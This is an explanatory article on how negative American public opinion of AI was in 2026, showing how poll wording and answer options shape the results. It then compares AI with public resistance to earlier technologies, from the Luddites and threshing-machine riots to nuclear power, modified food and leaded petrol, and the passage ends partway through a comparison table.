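# Why the public is hostile to AI, and how this compares with earlier technologies

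## How negative is public opinion of AI, and how is it measured?

Pollsters have tracked public opinion of AI since about 2021, most closely in the United States, where opinion is mainly negative. In each of the main US surveys of 2026, more people viewed AI negatively than positively, though the margin varied considerably. Between 39% and 57% of Americans gave a negative answer when asked about AI in general, and much of that range comes from differences in question wording and answer options. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports a mix of concern and excitement across 37 countries, with pessimism about jobs and inequality.

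### The questions

Most polls about a technology ask people to judge it or to say how they feel about it. Questions that ask for a judgement include "is AI good or bad for society?" and "will it do more harm than good?" A forced-choice question allows only those two answers. Other questions add a middle option, such as "equal amounts of harm and good", which people who lean only slightly one way can choose. To measure feelings, Pew Research Center, a non-partisan US research organisation, asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. NBC News includes AI in the list of politicians and institutions that it asks voters to rate, and calculates net favourability by subtracting the percentage with a negative view from the percentage with a positive one.

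Poll results also depend on which area of life the question names. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University asked 1,397 adults whether AI would do more good or more harm in three areas, keeping the rest of the question the same (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). On education, 64% expected more harm than good and 27% the reverse. On "your day-to-day life" the figures were 55% and 34%. On healthcare they were 45% and 43%, a difference within sampling error. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that a Pew survey in June also found the public split on whether AI would improve or worsen patients' health, although 60% were uncomfortable with its use for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment and only 30% were comfortable. When a question names no area, respondents rely on their own idea of what "AI" means, and pollsters seldom know what that idea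 is.

People can be both concerned and excited about AI, which makes their feelings harder to measure. When Quinnipiac asked about the two separately, 80% of adults were very or somewhat concerned and 35% were very or somewhat excited, so at least 15% must have been both. Pew combines the two feelings in one question. Only 9% of its respondents in June 2026 were more excited than concerned, but that figure understates how many were excited, because another 37% chose "equally concerned and excited".

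### The people who answer

A probability panel is a standing group of people whom a pollster has recruited at random so that their answers can represent the whole population. Pew's is the American Trends Panel. According to *Methodology* (Park, 2026), Pew draws a random sample of households from the US Postal Service's list of addresses, which covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. It mails each household a letter and a small incentive, and invites the adult with the next birthday to join. For each survey, Pew samples from the panel's members. In October 2026 it approached 5,959 of them and 5,273 answered, a response rate of 88%. The margin of sampling error was plus or minus 1.5 percentage points.

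That 88% makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the response rate is 3% once Pew counts everyone who ignored the original letter or later dropped out. Weighting can bring the sample back into line with the population on traits such as age, but it cannot correct for a difference in outlook between people who agree to join a panel and people of the same age who throw the letter away. The margin of error does not cover this difference either, as it allows only for chance in who was drawn. Quinnipiac, whose interviewers call randomly generated landline and mobile numbers, gets answers that lean the same way as those from mostly online panels, which offers some reassurance.

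The alternative is the opt-in panel, which anybody can join and which can produce far worse errors. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five US surveys of AI for the research site Our World in Data and left out opt-in polls. As an example of their errors, he cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its probability panel, 3% agreed.

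### The main US surveys of 2026

Pew ran three surveys in 2026 that bear on general opinion. In February it asked 5,119 adults what effect AI would have over the next 20 years, and *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) published the answers in June. Also in June, Pew repeated its question about concern and excitement, and *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) gives the results. The third and largest survey, from 12 to 18 October, was of the 5,273 adults mentioned above. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026), published on 9 December, reports that more people now worry AI is moving too fast. The share expecting AI to harm the environment and schools over the next 20 years also rose sharply, and young adults drove both increases. *Americans have majorly soured on AI this year, Pew poll finds* (Bonk, 2026),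 an article on the technology site Engadget, highlights wariness about what AI will do to news and human relationships.

Gallup and Bentley University survey attitudes to business each year, and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) covers the AI questions from the May 2026 round. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports a poll conducted with The Washington Post and the pollster Ipsos, using Ipsos's probability panel. NBC News (2026) interviewed 1,000 registered voters, a narrower group than all adults, mostly by mobile phone and partly through an online survey sent by text message.

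| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Subject of the question | Negative | In between or no view | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues (Pew) | 17–23 February | 5,119 adults | Effect on society over 20 years | 40% | 31% equal, 13% not sure | 16% |
| NBC News | 27 February–3 March | 1,000 registered voters | General view of AI | 46% | 27% neutral | 26% |
| Quinnipiac University | 19–23 March | 1,397 adults | Harm or good in day-to-day life | 55% | 11% no opinion | 34% |
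| Gallup | 4–11 May | 3,270 adults | Harm or good in general | 39% | 52% equal | 9% |
| Park (Pew) | 22–28 June | 3,488 adults | Concern or excitement | 52% | 37% equal | 9% |
| ABC News | 9–13 October | 2,545 adults | Good or bad for society | 57% | no middle option | 42% |

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults conducted in late September by AP-NORC, the joint polling centre of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. Sixty-four per cent thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, a quarter thought the pace about right, and 8% thought it too slow. Pew had asked almost the same question in February, with "not sure" as an extra answer. Although 16% chose that answer, 63% still said "too quickly". The finding is therefore very robust for a polling result, but it measures something milder than dislike, because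 people can welcome a technology and still want it to arrive more slowly.

NBC's poll drew the most colourful coverage, because voters rated AI alongside parties and public figures. *People really hate AI but not as much as Iran—or Democrats* (Angelo, 2026) reports that AI's net favourability was minus 20, with only the Democratic Party (minus 22) and Iran (minus 53) scoring lower. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out President Trump's deportations, scored minus 18, and Trump scored minus 12. Gizmodo reported that AI was less popular than ICE.

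That is correct on net favourability, but the net scores hide how many voters liked and disliked each. ICE had 56% of voters against it and 38% for it, while AI had 46% against and 26% for. AI was disliked by ten points fewer voters than ICE, and its net score was lower only because so few voters liked it. Over a quarter were neutral on AI. Its low score in March 2026 was due as much to its lack of supporters as to the number of its opponents, and the other polls show the same pattern.

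### Why one poll finds 39% and another 57%

The negative figures in the table range from the 39% Gallup found in May to the 57% ABC News and its partners found in October. The answer options explain this gap better than a sharp turn against AI over the summer. Gallup let respondents say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did. ABC's respondents had to choose one side or the other, and nearly all did.

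If both samples held identical opinions and understood the two questions in the same way, removing the middle option would have split Gallup's middle group. The negative side would have gained 18 points, rising from 39% to 57%, and the positive side 33 points, rising from 9% to 42%. Those gains account for 51 of the middle group's 52 points. Under these assumptions, roughly a third of the people in the middle lean against AI and two thirds lean towards it.

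This would make sense if AI's supporters are mostly lukewarm, and ABC's figures suggest that they are. Seventeen per cent of its respondents called AI extremely bad for society and only 2% called it extremely good. People with mild opinions are the most likely to choose a middle option, so offering one reduces the positive share more than the negative share.

The assumption of identical opinions is too strong, because "does more harm than good" does not mean the same thing as "bad for society" and the two surveys were five months apart. If opinion worsened over those months, a forced-choice question in May would have produced a figure below 57%, and even fewer of Gallup's middle group would have been leaning against AI at the time.

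NBC's poll allows a better-controlled comparison, because the same voters answered both kinds of question in the same week. When they could choose a neutral answer, 46% viewed AI negatively and 26% positively. When NBC asked them to weigh costs against benefits, 57% thought the costs were greater and 34% the benefits (The Washington Times, 2026). The negative share rose by 11 points and the positive share by 8, so the people in the middle split fairly evenly, with a slight lean against AI. Among those who took a side, the negative proportion hardly changed (64% on the first question, 63% on the second).

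In both comparisons, the middle option can shift the negative figure by ten or twenty points without anyone changing their mind. The comparisons differ on which way the people in the middle lean. One reason may be that the two middle options mean different things. NBC's "neutral" appeals to people with no particular view, whereas Gallup's "equal amounts of harm and good" is a considered position that someone who uses AI and also worries about it can hold. Nearly twice as many people chose Gallup's option as chose NBC's.

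Pollsters can therefore publish very different headlines about "most Americans" without misreporting their results. ABC's headline in October 2026 was that most Americans call AI bad for society. Gallup used the heading "Most Americans Neutral on Impact of AI" in 2025, when 57% chose the middle option. The 52% who chose it in 2026 would have supported the same heading.

ABC's poll found a larger negative share than Gallup's but a smaller negative lead, 15 points compared with 30. ABC's 57% makes hostility look widespread, and Gallup's ratio of more than four to one makes it look overwhelming, so a writer who takes one number from each will give a worse picture than either pollster found. Across all the wordings, more people are negative than positive, as Roser concludes from his own five surveys, but only some questions show that most Americans are hostile.

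### The trend since 2021

Pew's question about concern and excitement, which Park follows year by year, gives the longest regular series.

| Answer | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Both equally | 45% | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
| More excited | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |

Nearly all of the change came between 2022 and 2023, when the "more concerned" share rose by 14 points. ChatGPT, which made AI familiar to a mass public, had appeared in 2022, so the timing fits, although a yearly series cannot establish the cause. The question's wording also changed after the first survey. As Roser points out, Pew referred in 2021 to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave a short definition. The later wording is simply "artificial intelligence (AI)". Pew treats the results as one trend,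 but some caution about the exact size of the change since 2021 is sensible.

Gallup's figures, which start in 2023, show a different trend. In that year's Bentley-Gallup survey, 40% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good, 10% expected more good than harm, and half chose the middle option. By May 2025, the share expecting more harm had fallen to 31%, and the share with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly had risen from 21% to 31%. Stephanie Marken, a senior partner at Gallup, said of the 2024 results that concern about harm had fallen as people grew more familiar with AI. But in 2026 the share expecting more harm rose to 39% and trust fell to 27%, even though familiarity had kept rising. That year, 70% of Americans called themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024. This suggests that familiarity alone is not enough to reduce concern.

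Gallup and Pew both found Americans about as negative about AI in mid-2026 as in 2023. Gallup's figure was 40% in 2023 and 39% in 2026, while Pew's was 52% in both 2023 and June 2026. Gallup's respondents had warmed to AI in between and then cooled again, while Pew's hardly moved. Pew's question may also be poor at detecting growing worry, because people who were already more concerned than excited in 2023 would give the same answer in 2026 even if their worry had deepened.

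Polls with other wordings do suggest that opinion worsened over the year. In Quinnipiac's polling, the share of respondents expecting AI to do more harm than good in day-to-day life rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Some of that rise came from people making up their minds, as the share without an opinion fell from 18% to 11%, while the share expecting more good fell only from 38% to 34%. Among those who gave an opinion, the negative share rose from 54% to 62%, a smaller but still real increase.

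In the latest poll, from December, 52% of Americans considered AI bad for humanity, up from 47% in August, according to Lenta.ru's *Больше половины американцев назвали ИИ вредным для человечества* (2026), a Russian report on the Reuters/Ipsos survey. Reuters linked the increase to recent failures in major transport and banking systems. The five-point rise is not large, since two polls can differ by a few points by chance, but it is consistent with the direction of Pew's October survey.

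### Young adults turned most

In 2023, 30% of Americans under 30 told Gallup that AI does more harm than good, ten points below the figure for all adults. The share fell to 27% in 2024, then rose to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026, eight points above the national figure. The 11-point rise from 2025 to 2026 was the largest in any age group. Over the same period, the share of under-30s with no trust at all in businesses' use of AI rose from 29% to 41%.

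Under-30s make up roughly a fifth of American adults, so their 11-point rise can explain only about two of the eight points by which Gallup's national figure rose between 2025 and 2026. Older people also became more negative that year. Since 2023, however, under-30s have become 17 points more negative while the national figure has barely changed, so Americans over 30 must have been slightly less negative in 2026 than in 2023. Much of the change over those three years was in which generation was more negative.

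Other polls also show that younger adults are now more negative about AI than older ones. In ABC's October survey, 65% of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 59% of those aged 30 to 39 and 53% of those aged 40 and over. The Greek Courier (2026), reprinting NBC's story about its March poll, gives AI a net favourability of minus 44 among voters aged 18 to 34 and plus 2 among men over 50. In Pew's February survey, 48% of under-30s expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over.

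Some of the gap in Pew's survey comes from older people not taking a position. A chart from the same study, Pew Research Center's *Young adults are more skeptical about AI’s future impact* (2026), describes older adults as "more unsure". That cannot be the whole explanation, because ABC's poll found a 12-point gap on a question that nearly everybody answered.

Quinnipiac's poll is the exception. Asked about harm in day-to-day life, 55% of Gen Z (people born from 1997 to 2008) and 58% of baby boomers answered negatively. With 1,397 respondents split into five generations, each group averaged under 300 people, so the poll could have missed a moderate age gap by chance. The gap may also depend on the subject of the question, since the same Gen Z respondents were much more pessimistic than older ones about the supply of jobs. Because four surveys point the other way and this is a single result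 from small samples, young adults are probably the most negative age group, though perhaps less so about their daily routine than about the country.

### The party split

Democrats are now more negative about AI than Republicans in every major poll, though the size of the gap varies widely. In Pew's June survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited, while about one in ten in each party were more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac's gap in March was also seven points (59% and 52%). In ABC's October poll, 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans called AI bad for society, a gap of 16 points. In AP-NORC's September poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly, a gap of 22 points.

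The two wide gaps come from polls taken in the autumn, a few weeks before the midterm elections. By then Trump had called warnings about AI a "hoax" and had met industry leaders at the White House. The gaps are only thin evidence that AI was becoming a partisan issue, because the four pollsters asked different questions and nobody has yet published results for the same question from before and after. Republicans in ABC's poll were the only party group in which more people thought AI good for society (51%) than bad, and almost half of them disagreed.

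Independents tend to resemble Democrats in their views of AI. In Quinnipiac's poll, 58% of independents expected more harm than good. In a Fox News survey of 1,001 registered voters in April, 64% of independents and 61% of Democrats were unfavourable to AI. Men and women differed more than the parties did on at least one question. Quinnipiac found that 61% of women and 49% of men expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, a gap of 12 points, compared with seven between the parties.

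Neither party has gained a clear advantage from the division in views. When Fox asked which would handle AI better, 51% of voters named the Democrats and 46% the Republicans. AP-NORC let people answer that neither could do a good job, and 39% did, while 23% chose the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. Here too, offering an extra answer made the electorate look largely unimpressed rather than divided.

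### Harm to society and harm to oneself

Americans expect AI to be worse for the country than for themselves. In Pew's February survey, 40% predicted a negative effect on society and 16% a positive one. Asked about themselves, 31% expected a negative effect and 23% a positive one. ABC's poll, which made respondents choose between good and bad, found the same pattern. In that poll, 57% called AI bad for society, but the public was evenly divided on whether it was good (50%) or bad (49%) for them personally. In both polls, the balance of positive minus negative answers was 16 points higher for self than for society, rising from minus 24 to minus 8 in Pew's and from minus 15 to plus 1 in ABC's. Including a middle option, as Pew did, greatly changes the individual percentages but apparently doesn't change this gap.

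Chatbot users are also more likely to say that chatbots help them than hurt them. About half of American adults now use chatbots. In Pew's survey, 30% of all adults said chatbots help their productivity, while 5% said chatbots hurt it. The figures were 28% and 5% for how well informed they are, and 21% and 11% for their creativity. These answers come only from people who chose to use chatbots, so they don't show how non-users would fare.

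The gap is widest on work. In Quinnipiac's poll, 70% of respondents thought AI would reduce the number of job opportunities, but only 30% of employed respondents were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at the university, said people seem more willing to predict a tougher job market than to imagine themselves losing out in it. This may reflect optimism, but the two answers are compatible. If AI eliminated one job in ten, people would be right to predict fewer jobs even though nine in ten workers could correctly expect to keep theirs.

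Some people are very worried about how AI will affect them, although opinion on this is evenly balanced overall. In ABC's poll, 15% thought AI extremely bad for them personally and 3% extremely good. Even on this personal question, 55% of Democrats called AI bad, while 57% of Republicans called it good.

Quinnipiac's best-known result is hard to place in this scheme. The 55% who expected AI to do more harm than good were asked about "your day-to-day life", which is worded as a question about oneself. Yet the figure is close to the 57% whom ABC found worried for society, and six points above the 49% who told ABC that AI was bad for them. Respondents may have taken "day-to-day life" to mean life in general. Even so, newspapers misreport the 55% when they quote it as a judgement on AI's effect on the country, because Quinnipiac's question didn't ask about that.

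## How did people respond to earlier technologies when they were new?

Regular opinion polling began only in the 1930s, so nobody knows what percentage of people disliked steam-powered looms or electric light. Historians of earlier technologies rely on threatening letters, petitions, court records and newspapers, which mostly record what the most determined opponents did. These sources are much better evidence of what people objected to, how governments responded and what ended the opposition than of how many people shared the hostility.

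### The Luddites

"Luddite" now means someone who dislikes new technology. The original Luddites were English textile workers who broke machinery between 1811 and 1816 in the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. In Nottinghamshire, where the attacks began, most of the machines they broke were of a kind knitters had used for years. *‘Engines of Mischief’* (Randall, 2006) traces the attacks there to falling pay and shoddy goods.

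Village knitters rented hand-operated knitting machines known as stocking frames and worked for merchants called hosiers, who paid them by the piece. Knitters made a proper stocking as a tube, but some hosiers switched to wide frames, which produced flat cloth that workers could cut up and sew into cheap stockings. Knitters had long accepted wide frames for other goods, but using them for stockings threatened the trade's prices at a time when war had disrupted exports and two poor harvests had made food expensive. In one letter, which included a drawing of a gallows, "Genaral Lud" told a hosier that nobody in four local places would take his work unless he paid full price and the stockings were properly made.

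The knitters combined violence with bargaining. Early in 1811, men in the village of Arnold disabled wide frames without lasting damage by removing a set of wires. The hosiers concerned refused to compromise, and in March a crowd there broke fifty frames. A public meeting of hosiers then recommended a return to the old prices, and the peace seems to have held through the summer. When the agreement collapsed in the autumn, the attacks resumed. At one house in November, the attackers smashed every wide frame and left the standard ones alone.

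The Luddites did not always choose their targets carefully. The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?* reproduces a poster offering £200 for information about men who broke five frames near Nottingham in January 1812. The workmen who operated the frames certified that they had been paid the full price for their work, although they had good reason to side with their employer in public.

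In Yorkshire, workers objected to the machines themselves. Croppers, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, expected the new shearing frames to destroy their trade, and from February 1812 they raided workshops around Huddersfield. By 1820 cropping had almost disappeared as an occupation, as they had expected.

The government sent thousands of troops and in 1812 made frame-breaking punishable by death. Nottingham's town clerk had warned that the death penalty would backfire, because his informants would not give evidence that might hang a man, and had complained that almost every knitter in the area supported the frame-breakers. According to The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*, the authorities hanged 17 men after a special court sat at York in January 1813. Three of them had murdered a mill owner. The knitters meanwhile petitioned Parliament to regulate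 their trade, but the House of Lords rejected the resulting bill. Disturbances continued on and off for several more years.

### The threshing-machine riots

In August 1830, farm labourers in Kent began a wave of unrest that spread to 45 counties and included more than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting and machine-breaking. The rioters used the name of another invented leader, Captain Swing. Many attacked threshing machines, which separated grain from its husks and stalks. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a rural labourer's winter income, and a horse-powered machine let one worker do the work of five.

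But the harvest had also been poor, landowners had fenced off much of the common land, and news had arrived of revolutions in France and Belgium. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether the machines mattered independently of these other factors. They searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned threshing machines, added machines listed in farming surveys, and compared the results with records of riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with at least one recorded machine and in 13.6% of those with none recorded.

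That gap doesn't prove that machines caused riots, since something else about a parish could have encouraged both. Farmers who expected trouble may also have avoided buying machines, which would hide part of the effect. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil type. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay, so heavy soil made machines less common for a reason unconnected with the labourers' mood. Parishes entirely on heavy soil had about half as many machines and roughly half as much rioting as parishes with no heavy soil. Before 1830, soil type had made no clear difference to unrest.

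The test assumes that soil affected riots only through the machines. It would mislead if, for example, the bad harvest hurt wheat-growing districts more than others. The size of the effect is also uncertain. The soil method gives about 6.5 extra riots for each recorded machine, compared with about 0.4 in the simpler analysis. But newspaper advertisements had revealed machines in only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters are known to have attacked one. If the records missed machines at that rate everywhere, there were about nine machines for each one recorded, and each machine would account for closer to 0.7 extra riots.

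Only about 5% of parishes had a recorded machine, and roughly nine in ten of the parishes that rioted had none on record. Missing records must explain some of this, but the riots were also about wages and poverty. According to *Kill the machines* (2020), an American Economic Association article on the research, the riots were never just resistance to technology.

The link between machines and riots was weaker where labourers could find other work. In the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns, it was only a third as strong as in the other half. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the commons, leaving labourers with little to live on besides wages. These comparisons are simple correlations that the soil test does not back up, but they fit the idea that people resist a machine most when they have no other way to make a living.

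Soldiers put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, although most of the condemned were not executed. A 2017 draft of the study, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that adoption of new technology and patenting slowed for decades in the affected areas. The published article omits that finding, so the finding is weak evidence that the rioters succeeded.

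### Electricity and radio

Other inventions alarmed people while selling fast. Electric lighting spread through American cities in the 1880s, along with overhead wires that could kill people. In October 1889, a lunchtime crowd in Manhattan watched a lineman named John Feeks die on the wires above the street. New York began tearing down unsafe wires, and companies moved more wires underground. Thomas Edison, whose company sold direct current, added to the fear by telling the public that his rivals' alternating current was too dangerous to use. The hazard was real, but engineers could reduce it without giving up electric light, and customers kept signing up.

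Radio spread even faster. According to *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020), Americans owned 6,000 sets in 1922, 1.5 million in 1923 and 44 million by 1940. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston, who had studied several hundred children, concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in the cinema, and compared them to alcoholics. A parenting magazine of the period complained that parents were powerless to keep radio out of the home, though parents had bought most of the sets. Alarm about radio therefore coexisted with great enthusiasm for it, often in the same household.

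### Nuclear power

The first nuclear power stations opened in the mid-1950s to great excitement. But *Our Nuclear Future*, by the physicist and historian Spencer Weart, makes clear that nuclear energy had raised both hope and fear from the start, and that the public had first encountered it as a bomb. Scientific American's *The Rise of Nuclear Fear*, a review of a book by Weart, simplifies slightly when it sums up the later history of radiation as a change from "Gee Whiz!" to "OH NO!"

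Organised opposition to nuclear power grew from the 1960s, when protests against particular sites began to merge into national movements across Europe. In the United States, the campaign drew on existing environmental groups. Accidents at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 and at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 gave opponents new evidence. *The Rise of Nuclear Fear* (Weart, 2012) recounts how protesters around the world challenged nuclear power again after the 2011 meltdown at Fukushima in Japan, and how Germany announced that it would close all its plants by 2022. The last German reactors shut down in April 2023.

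Weart attributes much of this to images of atomic war and contamination that people came to associate with power stations. Schneier (2012), in *Nuclear Fears*, quotes his argument that the same fear damaged trust in science. The share of Americans with "a great deal" of confidence in science fell from more than half in 1966 to about a third in 1973. But Americans were losing confidence in many institutions in those years, during the Vietnam War and the start of Watergate, so nuclear fear is unlikely to explain the whole fall.

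Computers spread over the same decades as nuclear power but met far less organised resistance. *Resistance to new technology and its effects on nuclear power, information technology* (Bauer, 1995) lists several differences between the two. People could decide how much to use a computer, whereas a country either built a nuclear plant or did not. The harms expected from computers, such as strained wrists, were likely but minor, while a reactor accident was improbable but could spread cancer-causing fallout across borders. Reactors were also large and expensive, stood in one place where protesters could gather, and came from a state industry with a military habit of secrecy.

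Computers aroused fears about jobs and surveillance, but these rarely led to mass action. One exception was West Germany, where computer-readable identity cards and the national census became major public issues in 1983 and 1987.

### Modified food in Europe

Genetically modified crops, whose DNA scientists have altered to give the plants a new trait, reached Europe in quantity in 1996 with shipments of American soya. The timing was bad because in March that year, after years of assurances that beef was safe, British ministers had admitted that mad cow disease had probably infected people. *Europe ambivalent on biotechnology* (1997), by an international team of researchers, reported widespread doubt among Europeans that public authorities could deal with their concerns. Many Europeans still accepted genetic engineering for some purposes.

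Their doubts about food nevertheless had large effects. British supermarkets removed modified ingredients from their own-brand products in 1999, and the European Union approved no new modified crops for almost six years from 1998. In 2015 it allowed member states to ban farmers from growing even approved crops, and more than half did. Opposition has lasted for about three decades, although major scientific reviews have found that the modified foods on sale are as safe to eat as conventional ones.

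Health was only one of the objections to genetically modified crops. Opponents also disliked the patenting of living things and the power of seed companies, and they feared that modified plants would spread beyond the fields where farmers planted them. A finding that the food is safe to eat doesn't address these other concerns.

### Gains for a few, risks for many

Calestous Juma, a Harvard scholar of innovation policy, studied disputes over new technology across nearly 600 years, from coffee to genetically modified salmon. In The Conversation's *When people become innovation’s greatest threats*, an interview about his book, he argues that people oppose new technologies to avoid losing income, identity, power or a way of seeing the world, not merely because the technologies are new.

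In his account, resistance begins when a group expects such a loss. It grows if people think that a few will benefit while many bear the risks, or that the harm will come immediately and the benefits much later. Opponents then look for allies, demand proof of safety or seek laws against the product, as opponents of margarine did in the United States. Officials often reply with scientific evidence, which may make matters worse if it doesn't address the loss people fear. The Belfer Center's *Innovation and Its Enemies*, a summary of the book, adds that public arguments about health, morals or the environment often hide economic concerns, and that distrust of institutions adds to them.

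People have opposed some new technologies that mainly benefited others. The first genetically modified crops mainly helped farmers and seed companies, and shoppers saw no clear benefit in return for any risk they thought they were taking. Juma similarly says that much of the opposition to modified crops in Africa comes from people feeling excluded from their development. Threshing machines, which led to riots, raised landowners' profits and cut the income of the far more numerous labourers.

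The Luddites fit Juma's formula of few winners and many at risk less easily. In a handbill printed in Manchester in March 1812, someone writing as "An Old Weaver" argued that machines made cloth cheaper for everybody, and asked what right a few had to complain when all the rest benefited. The writer was defending the factories, but had a point about numbers. Millions of people gained a little from cheaper stockings and cloth, while a small trade lost heavily and resisted fiercely. Juma's formula therefore seems better at explaining how widely opposition spreads than how intense it becomes.

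Juma also describes resistance as driven by perceptions and "not actual evidence", but the croppers had excellent evidence. His general claim is hard to disprove because he uses "loss" so broadly that almost any objection could count as one. His more specific claims about who gains and when are easier to check.

### The cycle of technology panics

Amy Orben, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, writes about a different kind of alarm, mostly over what children do in their free time. She describes technology panics, which are waves of intense public worry about a new technology, as a cycle of four stages. She names the cycle after Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to roll the same boulder uphill for ever.

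The cycle starts when a technology becomes popular and people connect it with some wider problem that already troubles them. In 1950s America, the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency. In the second stage, politicians take up the cause. They can win attention as defenders of children and avoid harder subjects such as inequality, while leaving scientists to look for answers. Wertham's work helped bring in restrictions on comics, but teenage aggression remained a problem.

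Researchers start almost from scratch with each new technology, because they have no general theory that carries over from older media. They first ask whether the technology as a whole harms children as a whole, and only later distinguish between different children and different kinds of content. By then, policymakers have often run out of patience. A US task force named television violence as a major contributor to violence in American society, although an important earlier study had found that television did not make children more aggressive.

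In the last stage of Orben's account, a newer technology arrives and public attention moves on before research has settled whether the panic was justified. She finds no case among radio, comics, television, video games and social media in which evidence calmed the public.

Her theory best explains reactions to entertainment and communication technologies. It explains less about the Luddites, who could judge their own pay without researchers, or about nuclear power, which continued to alarm people after home computers and the internet arrived.

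### Resistance as useful information

Martin Bauer, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, compares public resistance to acute pain. Pain draws attention to something that may be going wrong and makes a person reconsider what they are doing. Resistance can do the same for designers and governments, although the word can suggest that the technology is right and its opponents are an obstacle. In his closing chapter, *Towards a functional analysis of resistance*, Bauer says resistance should make designers and governments consider whether to continue with a project and, if so, how.

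New York's response to its dangerous wires is a good example of acting on a warning. The Nottingham hosiers also acted on one in March 1811, when they agreed to restore the old prices. The frame-breaking stopped for as long as the agreement held. Parliament treated the later attacks mainly as crimes and learned much less from them.

Bauer objects to treating opponents of a technology as ill, because that lets others ignore their reasons. In *Technophobia*, he notes that nineteenth-century doctors called bad reactions to railways "siderodromophobia", and that some participants in the American nuclear debate spoke of "nuclear phobia".

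The comparison with pain has limits, some of which Bauer accepts. Pain can be much worse than the injury that causes it, and a serious disease may cause no pain until it is advanced. Similarly, strong resistance is a reason to investigate a technology, but it doesn't show how dangerous the technology is, and a lack of resistance doesn't prove that it is safe.

### Do panics always fade?

Many writers conclude from this history that fears of new technology come to nothing. *Avoiding Irrelevance*, a paper about psychologists' bias against new technology, states that early concerns prove exaggerated and then inaccurate once a technology is in mass use. ITIF's *Technology Panic Attacks, From Radio to Social Media, With Amy Orben* (2020), a podcast from a Washington think tank, presents panics as predictable cycles stirred up by "fear mongers". *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* (2026) suggests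 more cautiously that at least some current concerns about AI may subside, as earlier concerns about portable cameras did.

Few people now worry that novels or radio plays will ruin the young. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* reports that personal experience of a technology makes people less inclined to believe that it corrupts youth. Such worries probably fade because, as generations replace each other, fewer people remember life without the technology.

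Opposition to a new technology does not always fade. Nuclear power has faced organised opposition for more than half a century, and genetically modified food has faced it in Europe for about 30 years. Opinion of nuclear power has improved in several countries during the 2020s, so opposition to it may yet fade, but that opposition has already closed Germany's entire nuclear power industry. A government or company that had waited for the panic to pass would have lost projects for several decades.

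The examples are also a biased sample. People who compile lists of past panics look for fears that now seem silly, so they include Socrates' complaint about writing but leave out early warnings about asbestos. In 1898, British factory inspectors reported that asbestos dust harmed workers, but Britain did not finish banning the material until 1999. A fair test would start with all the warnings from a given period and count how many proved right.

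Some of the fears on the lists were well founded. Orben quotes a 1935 article by Sidonie Gruenberg, director of the Child Study Association of America, that says parents had been frightened by the cinema, the telephone, the comic strip and the car. Cars were then killing more than 30,000 Americans a year. The public came to accept the car despite those deaths, and road design, safety laws and seat belts later made it much safer per mile.

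Leaded petrol is an even stronger counterexample, because the panic faded although the fear was justified. In October 1924 five workers died after exposure to the lead additive at a New Jersey refinery. Newspapers reported the deaths, several cities and states banned the fuel, and its maker suspended sales. A committee appointed by the US Surgeon General then found no good grounds for a ban, sales resumed in 1926 and the alarm faded. Further research was left largely to the industry. Americans kept using leaded petrol in their cars until the mid-1990s, and the lead in the exhaust harmed the brains of several generations of children.

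Orben does not use her cycle to dismiss public fears. In 2025 she and J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University argued in *Science* that research on digital technology is too slow to protect people. According to the University of Cambridge, they say technology companies use the lack of firm evidence to resist regulation, as oil and chemical companies did. They propose creating public registers of harm and letting governments test remedies before the evidence is complete. If they are right, some panics fade because the people who could have shown the harm lacked the data or money.

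Whether the alarm died down, whether the technology spread, and whether the fear was correct are separate questions. Leaded petrol spread and the alarm about it died down, even though the fear was correct. In Europe, alarm about genetically modified food persisted and largely stopped the technology, though evidence has not supported the fear that the food was unsafe to eat.

### Brief alarm and lasting opposition

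Some opposition ended because the opponents lost. The croppers' resistance ended soon after their trade did, and the state hanged many of the Luddites or transported them to penal colonies. Where people remained free to object, differences between the cases help explain how long they kept objecting.

| Technology | Could one person avoid it? | Benefit to the user | Worst harm feared | Opposition |
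|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | Largely, by not buying a set | Obvious | Nervous or badly behaved children | Faded as newer media arrived |
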